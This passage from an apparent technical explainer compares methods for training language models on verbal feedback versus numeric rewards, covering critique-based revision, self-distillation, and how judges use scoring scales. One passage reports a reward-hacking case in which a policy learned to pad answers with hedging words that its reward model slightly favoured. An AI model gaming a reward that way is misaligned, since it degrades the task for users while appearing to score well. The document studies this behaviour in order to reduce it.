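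Critique-GRPO, from Zhang and colleagues, uses revisions more sparingly. The policy writes a group of first attempts, and the grader gives each a reward and a critique. If any attempt is correct, training proceeds as in GRPO. Otherwise, the policy revises each attempt with its critique in the prompt. The code adds a few of these revisions to the group, picking correct ones first, then compares each response's reward with the enlarged group's average.

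If a group contains four failed versions of the median function and one correct revision, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.2. Critique-GRPO subtracts this average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the revision gets an advantage of +0.8 and each failed attempt gets −0.2. Revisions are added only when every first attempt has failed, so the group always contains zeros and its average never reaches 1. A correct revision therefore always has a positive advantage, and the shared baseline doesn't cause the collapse that Song and colleagues had to avoid. If the revisions all fail too, the advantages are zero and the model still learns nothing from the prompt.

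As in RLTF-SD, the update adjusts the probability of the revision given only the original question. Zhang and colleagues also give extra weight to revision tokens to which the model currently assigns low probability, and they drop the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. Both changes let the policy move further toward unfamiliar solutions. Zhang and colleagues add only a few revisions per group because large numbers of unfamiliar responses can make the model's output too random.

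### Re-scoring the original attempt

*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), by Hübotter and colleagues, trains a model on feedback without needing a revision. The policy writes a response, and the code obtains feedback on it. The same model then processes the response again with the feedback in its prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the *self-teacher*. Training moves the model's token probabilities without feedback toward its probabilities with feedback.

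The size of the adjustment depends on the position in the response and on the token. For a candidate token *v* at position *t*, the advantage is

*A*ₜ(*v*) = log π(*v* | *x*, *c*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) − log π(*v* | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)

where *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before position *t*. The advantage is positive if the feedback makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. If the feedback makes no difference, the advantage is zero.

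In one of the paper's examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the model re-scores its own code with this sentence in the prompt, most tokens keep about the same probability. The large changes are at the end of the range, where the code has to change. GRPO would have penalized every token in the function equally.

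The formula also applies to tokens the model did not write. In the experiments, the code compares the 20 or 100 most likely tokens at each position, so an update can make a better alternative more likely as well as making the mistake less likely. GRPO computes an advantage only for the token the model wrote.

The training loss is the sum, over all positions, of the *KL divergence* between the predictions without and with feedback. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero when they are equal. The code treats the self-teacher's predictions as fixed and doesn't send gradients through them. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore feedback, which would also make the two predictions equal. Hübotter and colleagues further stabilize training by using a slowly updated copy of the model as the self-teacher. Training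 eventually broke down when they used the current weights for both sets of predictions.

The self-teacher's prompt contains the feedback but not the failed attempt, which appears only as the response to be scored. Hübotter and colleagues tested the effect of adding the attempt to the prompt by having the self-teacher write new answers. Seeing the attempt apparently made the model stick to it, since 30% of the new answers led to the same output from the test run as the old one, compared with 10% when the prompt left the attempt out.

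A model trained with SDPO can learn from feedback even when the feedback isn't good enough to produce a correct revision. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on 19 programming questions that Qwen3-8B rarely solves. At the start, the model never solved 78% of the questions even with feedback in its prompt, so RLTF-SD would have had no correct revisions to imitate on those questions. Repeated re-scoring still led to solutions on many of them, presumably because a model can detect that one line is wrong without being able to write the whole program.

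When the grader returns only a number, SDPO uses a successful attempt from the same group as feedback. In a failed response, tokens that make sense next to the correct program keep their probability or gain some, while the tokens where the response goes wrong tend to become less likely. The code re-scores a successful attempt using that attempt itself as the correct solution, which mostly makes its tokens more likely. The number only determines which attempts count as solved. If every attempt fails and the grader returns only zeros, there is no solution to show and no error message to read, so SDPO has about as little to learn from as GRPO.

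### The implied advantage

SDPO treats a difference between two log-probabilities as an advantage. The same calculation works for a whole response. Its *implied advantage* is

log π(*y* | *x*, *c*) − log π(*y* | *x*)

or the change in the response's log-probability when the feedback enters the prompt. It is a way to read a number off a sentence. If "mostly correct" raises a response's log-probability by 0.3, then 0.3 is what the sentence is worth to this model, for this response and this prompt.

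*Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) justifies the word "advantage" with a theorem. The idea comes from a common kind of policy update, in which the new policy is

π′(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) · exp(*A*(*s*, *a*) / β) / *Z*(*s*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action, *A* is the advantage of the action, and β sets how cautious the update is. *Z*(*s*) is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a language model, the situation can be the prompt and the action can be the response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

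*A*(*s*, *a*) = β · [log π′(*a* | *s*) − log π(*a* | *s*) + log *Z*(*s*)]

Let π′ be the policy with feedback in its prompt. The formula gives the advantage that would have produced the change from π to π′, even though nobody computed one to make that change. According to the theorem, for any two policies that give every action a probability strictly between 0 and 1, this quantity is the advantage under some reward function.

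A small example shows what this does and does not guarantee. It uses the same three versions of the median function, with β set to 1 and invented probabilities. One piece of feedback is a true test result, "Input [1, 2, 3, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3". The other is a false critique, "The mistake is that you sort the list".

| Version | No feedback | With test result | Implied advantage | With false critique | Implied advantage |
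|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the upper middle item | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 | 0.20 | −1.10 |
| Averages the two middle items | 0.30 | 0.75 | +0.92 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| Never sorts the list | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | +1.95 |

The first entry is log(0.15 / 0.60), or −1.39. These numbers omit log *Z*(*s*), which is the same for all three versions. Advantages are ordinarily defined to average zero across the policy's own responses, which would require adding 0.56 to each number in the test-result column. Adding this constant doesn't change the differences between the versions, and on average it doesn't affect a policy update.

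The theorem applies equally to both columns. The implied advantages fit a reward function that favors averaging the middle items after the test result, and one that favors leaving the list unsorted after the false critique. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that it is the grader's. For a task with a single decision, this guarantee is almost trivial, because the reward can be defined as the log-ratio itself. The proof is harder for tasks with many steps, where one reward function has to account for the advantages at every step, but the guarantee is no stronger.

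Experiments are therefore needed to check whether the implied advantage matches the real one. The paper uses a small game in which the true advantage of every move can be calculated exactly. An agent in a corridor of ten cells has to fetch a key at the left end and unlock a door at the right end. After each episode, a language model reads a record of the episode and writes advice for each step. The researchers then compare the policy's probabilities with and without that advice, and average the results over episodes. With about ten episodes, the estimates were as accurate as those from averaging the actual returns of about 1,000 episodes.

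When the researchers asked the language model which step was critical, its answer included only the moment of picking up the key. The advantages implied by the comparison of probabilities also pointed to some earlier steps, where the agent had to decide to head for the key and the policy often got it wrong. This is encouraging, but a match in a ten-cell corridor with four possible actions is weak evidence about essays or large programs.

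For a perfectly trained feedback-conditional policy, one can work out the reward behind the implied advantage. By Bayes' rule, the implied advantage relative to the reference policy equals

log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is how often the judge writes *c* about responses to this prompt overall. In the earlier example, the judge writes "Correct and clear" about 80% of the correct functions and 27.5% of all functions, so the correct version has an implied advantage of log(0.80 / 0.275), or about +1.07. The reward here does come from the judge. But it reflects how readily the judge uses a phrase, which isn't the same as the score. If a judge writes "Correct and clear" equally often about answers that it scores 7 and answers that it scores 9, the phrase gives both the same implied advantage.

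Hübotter and colleagues point out that in SDPO, by contrast, the self-teacher's predictions define the reward. If the model misreads the feedback, training reinforces the misreading.

The same words can also have opposite effects in the two methods. A feedback-conditional policy with "Incorrect" in its prompt should write something incorrect, because the word describes the response it is about to write. In SDPO, the word describes an earlier attempt and the prompt asks for a correct solution, so "Incorrect" should make mistakes less likely. An implied advantage is therefore meaningful only together with the prompt template that produced it.

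### Predicting the feedback

In the methods so far, the model reads the feedback or writes responses that fit it. RLTF-FM, the other method from Song and colleagues, trains the model to write the feedback. The "FM" stands for feedback modeling. After the policy has written a response and the judge has criticized it, the code shows the policy the prompt and the response, and asks for a critique. The *feedback loss* is

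−log π(*c* | *x*, *y*)

where *c* is the judge's actual critique and the prompt includes the request for one. The loss is small when the policy would have written much the same critique. The code treats the response as fixed text, so this loss changes only how well the model predicts the critique. Training combines it with ordinary reinforcement learning by maximizing

expected reward − λ · feedback loss

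where λ sets how much the critiques count.

Learning to write critiques may improve a model's answers because the model uses the same weights for both. To predict that a judge will complain about even-length lists, the model has to detect that the code mishandles them, and it may then use the same internal features when it writes code.

Song and colleagues support this with a theoretical analysis of the early stage of training, when nearly every attempt fails. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, reliably estimating even one component of the reward gradient takes on the order of 100 attempts. The few successes may also teach the model only a narrow set of features. But a critique is available for every failure, and each token of the critique is a training target. The analysis assumes a fixed collection of responses and a much simplified model, so it explains how feedback modeling could help but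 does not prove that it helps in practice.

The reward term seems essential when feedback is brief. When Luo and colleagues trained a model only to predict their judge's short comments from the responses, its average accuracy on mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Their own method does the reverse, predicting the response from the feedback.

A model trained with RLTF-FM can also critique its own answers when no judge is available. It writes an answer, then a critique, then a revision. Song and colleagues let the model repeat this for up to five rounds and found that the improvement leveled off after a few.

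### Where the number survives

All of these methods train on words, but most of them also rely on a scalar reward somewhere:

| Method | What the words do | What the scalar does |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy | Form part of the prompt under which a response becomes more likely | Selects training examples and positive phrases |
| RLTF-SD | Lead to a revision | Sets the direction and size of each update |
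| Critique-GRPO | Lead to a revision when every first attempt fails | Sets the direction and size of each update |
| SDPO | Change the probabilities that the model learns to match | Determines which attempts count as solved |
| RLTF-FM | Serve as text for the model to predict | Weights the reinforcement learning part, but not the feedback loss |

In RLTF-SD and Critique-GRPO, the scalar reward provides a check on the verbal feedback. If a judge's false critique leads the policy to remove the call that sorts the list, the tests fail and the revision earns no positive advantage. SDPO and the feedback-conditional policy have no such check during the update.

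One can add the check to SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a mixture in which each token's advantage is

λ · (GRPO advantage) + (1 − λ) · (SDPO advantage)

with λ set to 0.9. Suppose a failed response has a GRPO advantage of −0.5, and the feedback gives its faulty token an SDPO advantage of −1.39 and leaves a correct token at 0. The mixture gives the faulty token about −0.59 and the correct one −0.45. Both still go down, but the faulty one goes down more. The mixture helped the smallest model they tried, whose reading of feedback is less reliable, and slightly hurt larger ones.

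How much the exact wording matters also depends on whether the method still uses the number to set the size of the update. Suppose the median function scores 0.7 and the feedback is "mostly correct". In RLTF-SD, the phrase only has to help the policy write a better revision, and the rewards then set the size of the update, so it makes little difference whether the model takes the phrase to mean 0.7 or 0.5. In SDPO, the size of the update depends entirely on how far the phrase moves the model's probabilities. If "mostly correct" hardly moves them, the model learns almost nothing from the three failed tests. If it has the same effect as "incorrect", the update is the same as it would be for a score of 0.

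## What is lost when scores become phrases

When a training script replaces a score of 0.7 with "mostly correct", some information disappears, and no choice of wording can restore it. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. It applies to any chain of steps in which each step uses only the result of the step before. Here a response leads to a score, and the score leads to a phrase. The phrase can then contain at most as much information about the response as the score did:

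I(*y*; *t*) ≤ I(*y*; *s*)

In this formula, *y* is the response, *s* is the score, and *t* is the phrase. *I* stands for *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

The limit holds for any wording because the script's only input is the score, even if the script picks at random from twenty ways to write "mostly correct" or expands the phrase into a paragraph of encouragement.

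### Counting the bits

If a grader can send *n* equally likely messages, each carries log₂(*n*) bits. Ten tests have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures. The last column of the table shows how many of these patterns remain possible after each kind of feedback on the median function, which passes 7 tests. The three phrases are "mostly wrong" for 0 to 3 passes, "partly correct" for 4 to 6 and "mostly correct" for 7 to 10.

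| Feedback | Possible messages | Maximum information | Patterns still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tests passed | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1 |
| Number of tests passed | 11 | 3.46 bits | 120 |
| One of three phrases | 3 | 1.58 bits | 176 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 1,023 |

By this measure, the biggest loss occurs when the code counts the passed tests and discards the list of which ones passed, before anyone chooses a phrase.

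Real feedback carries less than these maximums, because some messages are more likely than others. If two even-length tests always pass or fail together, for example, only 512 patterns can occur, and the full list carries at most 9 bits. The effect is larger for pass-or-fail rewards on hard problems. If 5% of attempts pass, the average information per attempt is

−0.05 · log₂(0.05) − 0.95 · log₂(0.95) ≈ 0.29 bits

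Rarer outcomes carry more information. When a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, a pass carries 4.3 bits and a failure carries 0.07 bits, for an average of about 0.29 bits per attempt. Song and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as working from a single bit per attempt, so on this problem it works from less than a third of that amount.

Free text can carry far more information than a numeric score. Ye and colleagues, whose coach writes general advice instead of scoring, compare the two. A score from 1 to 10 carries up to log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, and a reward model that outputs a 16-bit number can carry up to 16 bits. Advice of 1,024 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 150,000, could carry up to 1,024 × 17.2, or about 17,600 bits, over 5,000 times the capacity of the 1-to-10 score.

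They add that this is the text's theoretical capacity, and that redundancy in language and imperfect advice can make the usable supervision much smaller. The gap can be large because nearly all strings of 1,024 tokens are gibberish that no coach would write. Capacity also doesn't depend on where the text comes from. Suppose a script stored ten essays of 1,024 tokens each and used the score to pick one. Each message would have a capacity of 17,600 bits but carry at most 3.3 bits about the response.

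One experiment limits verbal feedback to the amount of information a 1-to-10 score can carry. The coach either picks one of nine fixed directives, such as "Improve factual accuracy and correctness of claims", or sends an empty message, so there are ten possible messages. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 64.8 on held-out user requests before training. It reached 66.3 with the directives, 67.7 with ordinary reinforcement learning on 1-to-10 scores, and 68.6 with the coach's full advice. These results are roughly what one would expect if the limit mattered, but the model also reached 68.1 when the text was only the rubric for the prompt, which contains no information about the response. Much of the benefit of the longer text in this experiment may therefore come from what it adds about the task.

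### What bins do to an update

Converting scores to levels can erase differences that GRPO would otherwise use. Suppose four attempts pass 7, 8, 9 and 10 tests. If the reward is the pass count, their advantages range from −1.34 to +1.34. If the reward is instead 0 for "mostly wrong", 1 for "partly correct" and 2 for "mostly correct", all four attempts get a 2 and every advantage is zero, even though one program passes all 10 tests.

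A wider group shows what happens at a boundary:

| Tests passed | Advantage from the count | Level | Advantage from the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.49 | 0 | −1.51 |
| 6 | −0.09 | 1 | −0.30 |
| 7 | +0.26 | 2 | +0.90 |
| 10 | +1.31 | 2 | +0.90 |

Going from 6 passed tests to 7 changes the advantage by 1.21 instead of 0.35, and going from 7 to 10 doesn't change it.

With a pass-or-fail reward, the jump is larger still. *SPPO* (2026) derives an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for each passing response and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for each failing one, where *p* is the share of the group that passes. The gap between them is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is never less than 2. If seven of eight programs pass all ten tests, the gap is about 3, whether the eighth program fails one test or all ten.

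*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, compares a binary reward to two plateaus with a cliff between them and a continuous reward to a ramp. It recommends continuous rewards unless the task really is pass or fail and the model already succeeds sometimes.

Methods that put the phrase in the prompt lose the same detail in a different way. A feedback-conditional policy that has learned "mostly correct" from programs passing 7 to 10 tests should reproduce that whole mixture when given the phrase, without favoring programs that pass 10. In SDPO, four attempts with the same phrase still get updates, but any difference between those updates comes from how the model interprets its own code, because the grader's feedback is identical.

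### A staircase instead of a curve

Ye and colleagues built a small simulation of how lost levels affect a policy. The policy makes one decision, picking one of 200 tokens. The target distribution *p*\* over those tokens represents the preferences of an ideal feedback model. At each step the policy samples a token and receives feedback on it.

In the reinforcement learning runs, the feedback is a reward with *L* levels:

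*r*(*y*) = ⌊ (*p*\*(*y*) / max *p*\*) · (*L* − 1) + 0.5 ⌋

The formula divides a token's target probability by the highest target probability, scales the result to a range of 0 to *L* − 1, and rounds it to the nearest whole number. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, then maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a uniform distribution. In the other runs, which stand in for verbal feedback, training directly minimizes the KL divergence between the policy and *p*\*. This assumes the text conveys the target distribution completely.

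The researchers tried two targets. In the first, every token is either right or wrong, and the reward has two levels. Direct matching and reinforcement learning ended with nearly the same distribution, which matched the target. The second target is a smooth curve with two humps, and the reward has five levels. Direct matching reproduced the curve, but reinforcement learning produced a staircase in which all the tokens on the top step had the same probability, although the target gives them different ones.

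The steps follow from the mathematics. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best policy for this objective is

π(*y*) ∝ exp(*r*(*y*) / β)

so tokens with equal rewards get equal probabilities. With five levels, a token at 88% of the peak gets the top reward of 4, just like the peak itself, but a token at 87% gets 3. If β is 1, the policy makes the token at 87% about 2.7 times less likely than the one at 88%.

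Ye and colleagues offer the simulation as an intuition and say it neither reproduces full training nor proves a limit on all scalar rewards. Even without rounding, the formula above would give a smooth curve that generally differs from the target curve, because the policy depends on the exponential of the reward. Rounding therefore explains the steps, but not the whole difference between the two results. The runs that stand in for verbal feedback also receive the complete answer, which no real critique contains.

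### Where to put the boundaries

Someone who needs a few levels still has to decide where to cut. Suppose a pool contains three attempts at the median function, which pass 7, 9 and 10 tests, and three attempts at a harder task, a date parser, which pass 0, 2 and 5. Three common ways of sorting them into "low", "middle" and "high" give different results:

| Attempt | Tests passed | Equal-width bins | Quantile bins | Bins relative to the prompt |
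|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median function | 7 | high | middle | low |
| Median function | 9 | high | high | middle |
| Median function | 10 | high | high | high |
| Date parser | 0 | low | low | low |
| Date parser | 2 | low | low | middle |
| Date parser | 5 | middle | middle | high |

*Equal-width bins* divide the scale into parts of about the same size, here 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10. A label always stands for the same scores, which makes it easy to interpret. But labels carry less information when most scores fall in one part of the scale. If 90% of responses are "high" and 5% get each of the other labels, a label carries 0.57 bits on average, compared with 1.58 if all three labels were equally common.

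*Quantile bins* hold equal numbers of responses, as in Quark, which uses five reward tokens. Because the five labels are equally common, each carries 2.32 bits of information about the score, the most that five labels can. But part of that information reflects how easy the prompt is, which the policy can't change. For example, no attempt at the date parser gets "high", because responses to an easier task in the same pool score higher.

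*Bins relative to the prompt* compare a response only with other attempts at the same task, much as GRPO does, so every task has better and worse attempts to learn from. But the labels can mislead when read as ordinary English. A date parser that fails half its tests is labeled "high", while a median function that passes 7 tests is labeled "low". It would be accurate to call the date parser "better than your other attempts", but not to call it "good".

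### Judges use few of the levels they have

The calculations so far assume that the grader uses its whole scale, but judges often don't. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored the same 15,406 responses in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

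Counting the distinct values a judge uses overstates the detail in its scores, because a value used twice counts as much as one used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated how many equally used levels would give the same spread. The 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels, and a 1–5 scale to 3 to 4. The 0–100 scores had an entropy of 3.2 to 3.6 bits, which is about the capacity of a pass count on ten tests. A judge that used every value equally would reach 6.7 bits.

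Ties are more common when a judge has fewer scores to choose from. The researchers wanted to select the best of about four responses to each prompt as training data. Two or more responses tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts when the judge could only accept or reject, in 60–66% on the 1–5 scale, and in 40–47% on the 0–100 scale. The code broke these ties at random. This apparently did little harm, because no format reliably beat another after the researchers trained models on the selected data. Accept-or-reject did worse than the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons, but the gaps were too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment.

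Judges also tend to pick certain numbers, depending on the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the responses, criteria and judge (GPT-5-mini) the same and changed only the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, the judge gave the top score of 5 in 78.9% of cases. On a deliberately odd scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0, only 80% of the way up, in 58.5% of cases. A script that writes "excellent" for the top tenth of the scale would therefore praise most of the answers on the first scale and withhold the word from at least 58.5% of the same answers on the second. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer removed much of the discrepancy.

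In an extreme case from *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded Thai bar-exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores in one comparison with human examiners were either 3.5 or 7.5, so each carried at most one bit of information, little more than a pass or a fail. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses, and a training method that kept only the scores would have discarded whatever those analyses got right.

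Some of the lost detail can be recovered from the judge, which assigns a probability to each possible score before writing one. Suppose it gives one answer a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 5, and another a 55% chance of a 4 and a 45% chance of a 1. The most likely score is 4 in both cases, but the averages are 4.45 and 2.65. The average uses probabilities that the written score leaves out, so recovering this detail doesn't violate the data-processing inequality.

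Averaging of this kind works fairly well. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that it beat using the most likely judgment in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored pairs of answers on a 9-point scale, its most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the averages were 72% accurate on those pairs. Using a 99-point scale did not reduce the ties, which occurred in 20% of pairs.

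*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's separate scores for two answers contradicted its direct comparison of them. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, averaging over a finer scale reduced the contradiction rate from 23.32% to 14.89%.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that when a judge explains its reasoning before scoring, the probabilities it assigns to scores cluster around one value. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. If a judge writes verbal feedback before scoring, its score probabilities therefore contain less detail.

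### When coarse levels help

Some differences between scores aren't worth keeping, because they are only noise from the grader and a policy would do better not to learn from them.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 judges to rate preferred and rejected answers separately, and checked whether the ratings put them in the order that GPT-4 preferred. Their figures for two of the judges show what extra levels add:

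| Judge | Scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With ten levels, Llama ordered an extra 11.1% of pairs correctly and an extra 4.3% incorrectly, so most of the distinctions it added were correct. InternLM ordered an extra 17.4% correctly and an extra 17.8% incorrectly, which is no better than breaking the ties at random.

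Other comparisons also favor short scales. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), LLM judges agreed best with people on a 0–5 scale and worst on a 0–10 scale. In a test of 30 samples for *PersistBench* (2026), three judges gave identical scores 40% of the time on a five-point scale but only 13.3% of the time on a ten-point scale. Some of that drop is due to chance, since random scores match less often on a longer scale.

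GRPO can greatly amplify small amounts of noise. If four equally good answers get scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, dividing by the standard deviation produces advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. Four programs that pass 7, 8, 9 and 10 tests would get the same advantages. If all four answers fall into one bin, every advantage is zero, which is correct here because the answers are equally good.

Dropping the division is another remedy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards were fine-grained and noisy. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a recommender system on people's choices. An item that one person out of 40 named could earn the same advantage as one that all 40 named. The paper treats this as a worst case, but it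 uses a 0-or-1 reward partly to avoid it.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for coarse levels. In one example, a popular reward model scores answers to a request for a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not, gets −18.8.

They propose measuring two things separately. *Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two responses gets the higher score. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score, give or take a small tolerance. In their simplified model, the score is

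*r* = *s* · *u* + *d* + noise

where *u* is the true quality, a whole number, *s* is the distance between neighboring quality levels, *d* is a constant, and the noise is always smaller than *s*/2. Such a score always puts a better response above a worse one, so its discriminative ability is perfect. But equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. If there are only two quality levels, a cutoff halfway between them removes all the noise and keeps all the information about quality. For noise spread evenly over its range, the average of the two measures is then 1, while the raw score can't exceed 5/6 at any tolerance.

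The data-processing inequality implies that a label derived from a score can't contain more information about quality than the score does, but it can contain just as much if it discards only noise.

The hard part is finding the cutoff. Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times with a random 2% of its internal units switched off, and estimate each score's uncertainty from the variation. They then group responses to the same prompt whose scores are probably close together, and give each group a whole-number reward by rank. On a benchmark of prompts with several right answers, this raised the specificity of the reward model in the Wimbledon example from 42% to 53% and lowered its discriminative ability only from 99% to 97%. Splitting the scores at their median instead raised specificity to 60% but lowered discriminative ability to 68%, because a median cutoff separates responses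 whether or not they differ in quality.

One training experiment used a reward model that mostly rewarded correct answers but also slightly rewarded hedging words. A policy trained on the raw scores learned to fill its answers with "possibly" and got worse at the task. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its accuracy.

Viswanathan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four existing reward models. Grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and worsened none by that much. But this standard is loose. In one setting, average accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4%, which was still within one standard deviation because one failed run had made the results so variable. The researchers also warn that coarser rewards may slow learning and limit how good a model gets.

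Their evidence is about learned reward models and doesn't carry over directly to unit tests. A deterministic program passes the same tests every time, so the difference between 7 and 9 passes is not random noise, even if the pass rate is a rough guide to quality. Merging a judge's 7 and 8 into one phrase is easier to justify, particularly if the judge would swap them on another run. Girrbach and colleagues found that even the steadiest judges gave a response their most common rating in only 70–80% of repeated runs.

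## Does richer wording beat the bare score?

Supporters of verbal feedback argue that reinforcement learning throws away most of what a grader finds out. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's chocolate shavings and ganache and wants far more cherries, but reports only "4/5". The baker knows that this cake did better than a 3, but may have to bake many more to find out that it needed more cherries.

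The argument has three premises:

- The grader has information about the response that its score leaves out.
- The text contains this information.
- The policy can use the text to write better responses, including first attempts, for which it gets no feedback.

All three premises are plausible for the median function. The test log shows that even-length lists fail, an error message can include this, and a model trained on a lot of Python can probably fix the bug. But a checker that only compares final answers in mathematics can return little more than "incorrect", a judge may leave the key error out of its critique, and a small model may fail to interpret an error message. Even when the premises hold, a model trained on scores might catch up with a few more attempts, so a fair test has to compare methods using similar amounts of compute.

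Stanford AI Lab supports the argument with an experiment on drug molecules. A simulator estimates how strongly each molecule binds to a protein, and the evaluator adds a list of chemical properties. In one example, the list suggests that a molecule binds more weakly than another because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group the other has. A language model reads this feedback and writes new candidates. This method, Feedback Descent, needed on average 3.8 times fewer simulations than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method built for molecules.

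Feedback Descent improves a piece of text without changing the model's weights. Song and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own training methods. It scored 8.25 out of 10 on story writing, compared with 6.83 for GRPO, but solved only 5.5% of a set of logic puzzles, about as many as the untrained model. Feedback that improves one molecule or one prompt may therefore do little to improve a model's answers to new problems.

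### From exponential to linear search

There is also a theoretical reason to expect large gains. Critique-GRPO, by Zhang and colleagues, considers a problem whose solution has *L* steps with *k* options at each step, where only one sequence is correct, such as a combination lock with six dials and ten digits per dial.

If the only feedback is "wrong", a learner may have to try all 10⁶ combinations of a six-dial lock. If the feedback names the first wrong dial, the learner needs at most ten tries per dial. For example, "dial 3 is wrong" also implies that dials 1 and 2 are right, so the learner can change only dial 3. If the feedback also gives the right digit, one correction per dial is enough.

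| Feedback after a failed attempt | Search grows with | Six dials, ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | *k*ᴸ | 1,000,000 |
| Position of the first error | *k* · *L* | 60 |
| Position and correct digit | *L* | 6 |

The analysis builds on *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025), which introduces the *transfer eluder dimension*. Roughly, this is the largest number of attempts whose rewards can each be uncertain given the earlier feedback. A reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit that feedback but predict clearly different rewards for the attempt. When the lock's feedback is only right or wrong, almost any untried combination could still be correct after 500 failures, so the dimension is very large. When the feedback identifies the first error, each message rules out a large block of combinations. The paper gives an algorithm whose total shortfall from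 the best possible reward grows more slowly than the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on this dimension.

The drop from exponential to linear search depends on strong assumptions: there is one correct sequence, the critique always finds the first error, and the learner keeps every step the critique has cleared. A false critique could make the learner keep a wrong digit forever. The learner without critiques starts with no idea which combinations are likely, whereas a language model already strongly prefers some programs to others, and many different programs compute a median correctly. The real gap should therefore be far smaller than a million to sixty.

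The result also doesn't depend on words. A score that counts the correct dials before the first error would locate the error just as well and cut the search to the same 60 tries. The sentence "Your combination is wrong" leaves the worst case at a million tries. Words are most useful when the information won't fit on a simple scale, as with an explanation of how to repair a program.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues fits the predicted order. They collected the 29% of training questions that a Qwen2.5-7B model, which had stopped improving under reinforcement learning, failed in all four attempts. When the model revised its answers after a one-line verdict, with or without the correct answer, it solved about 7% of these questions. With step-by-step critiques, it solved 55.4%. So a model can use detailed feedback when it is in the prompt. The remaining question is how much of this ability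 can carry over to first attempts through training.

### The main comparisons

The table compares training on scores alone with training that also uses text. None of the policies gets feedback on its answers during the test, although the feedback-conditional policy has a phrase of praise in its prompt.

| Method | Policy | Source of the text | Test | Scores only | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
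| RLTF-SD | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-235B | Knights and Knaves puzzles | 37.3% | 80.2% |
| RLTF-SD | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-235B | MATH500 | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 42.66% | 47.08% |
| SDPO | Qwen3-8B | Test runs and the policy's own solutions | LiveCodeBench v6 | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | Average of five math benchmarks | 38.4% | 38.7% |
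| Coach | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B before training | User requests, score out of 100 | 79.2 | 80.0 |

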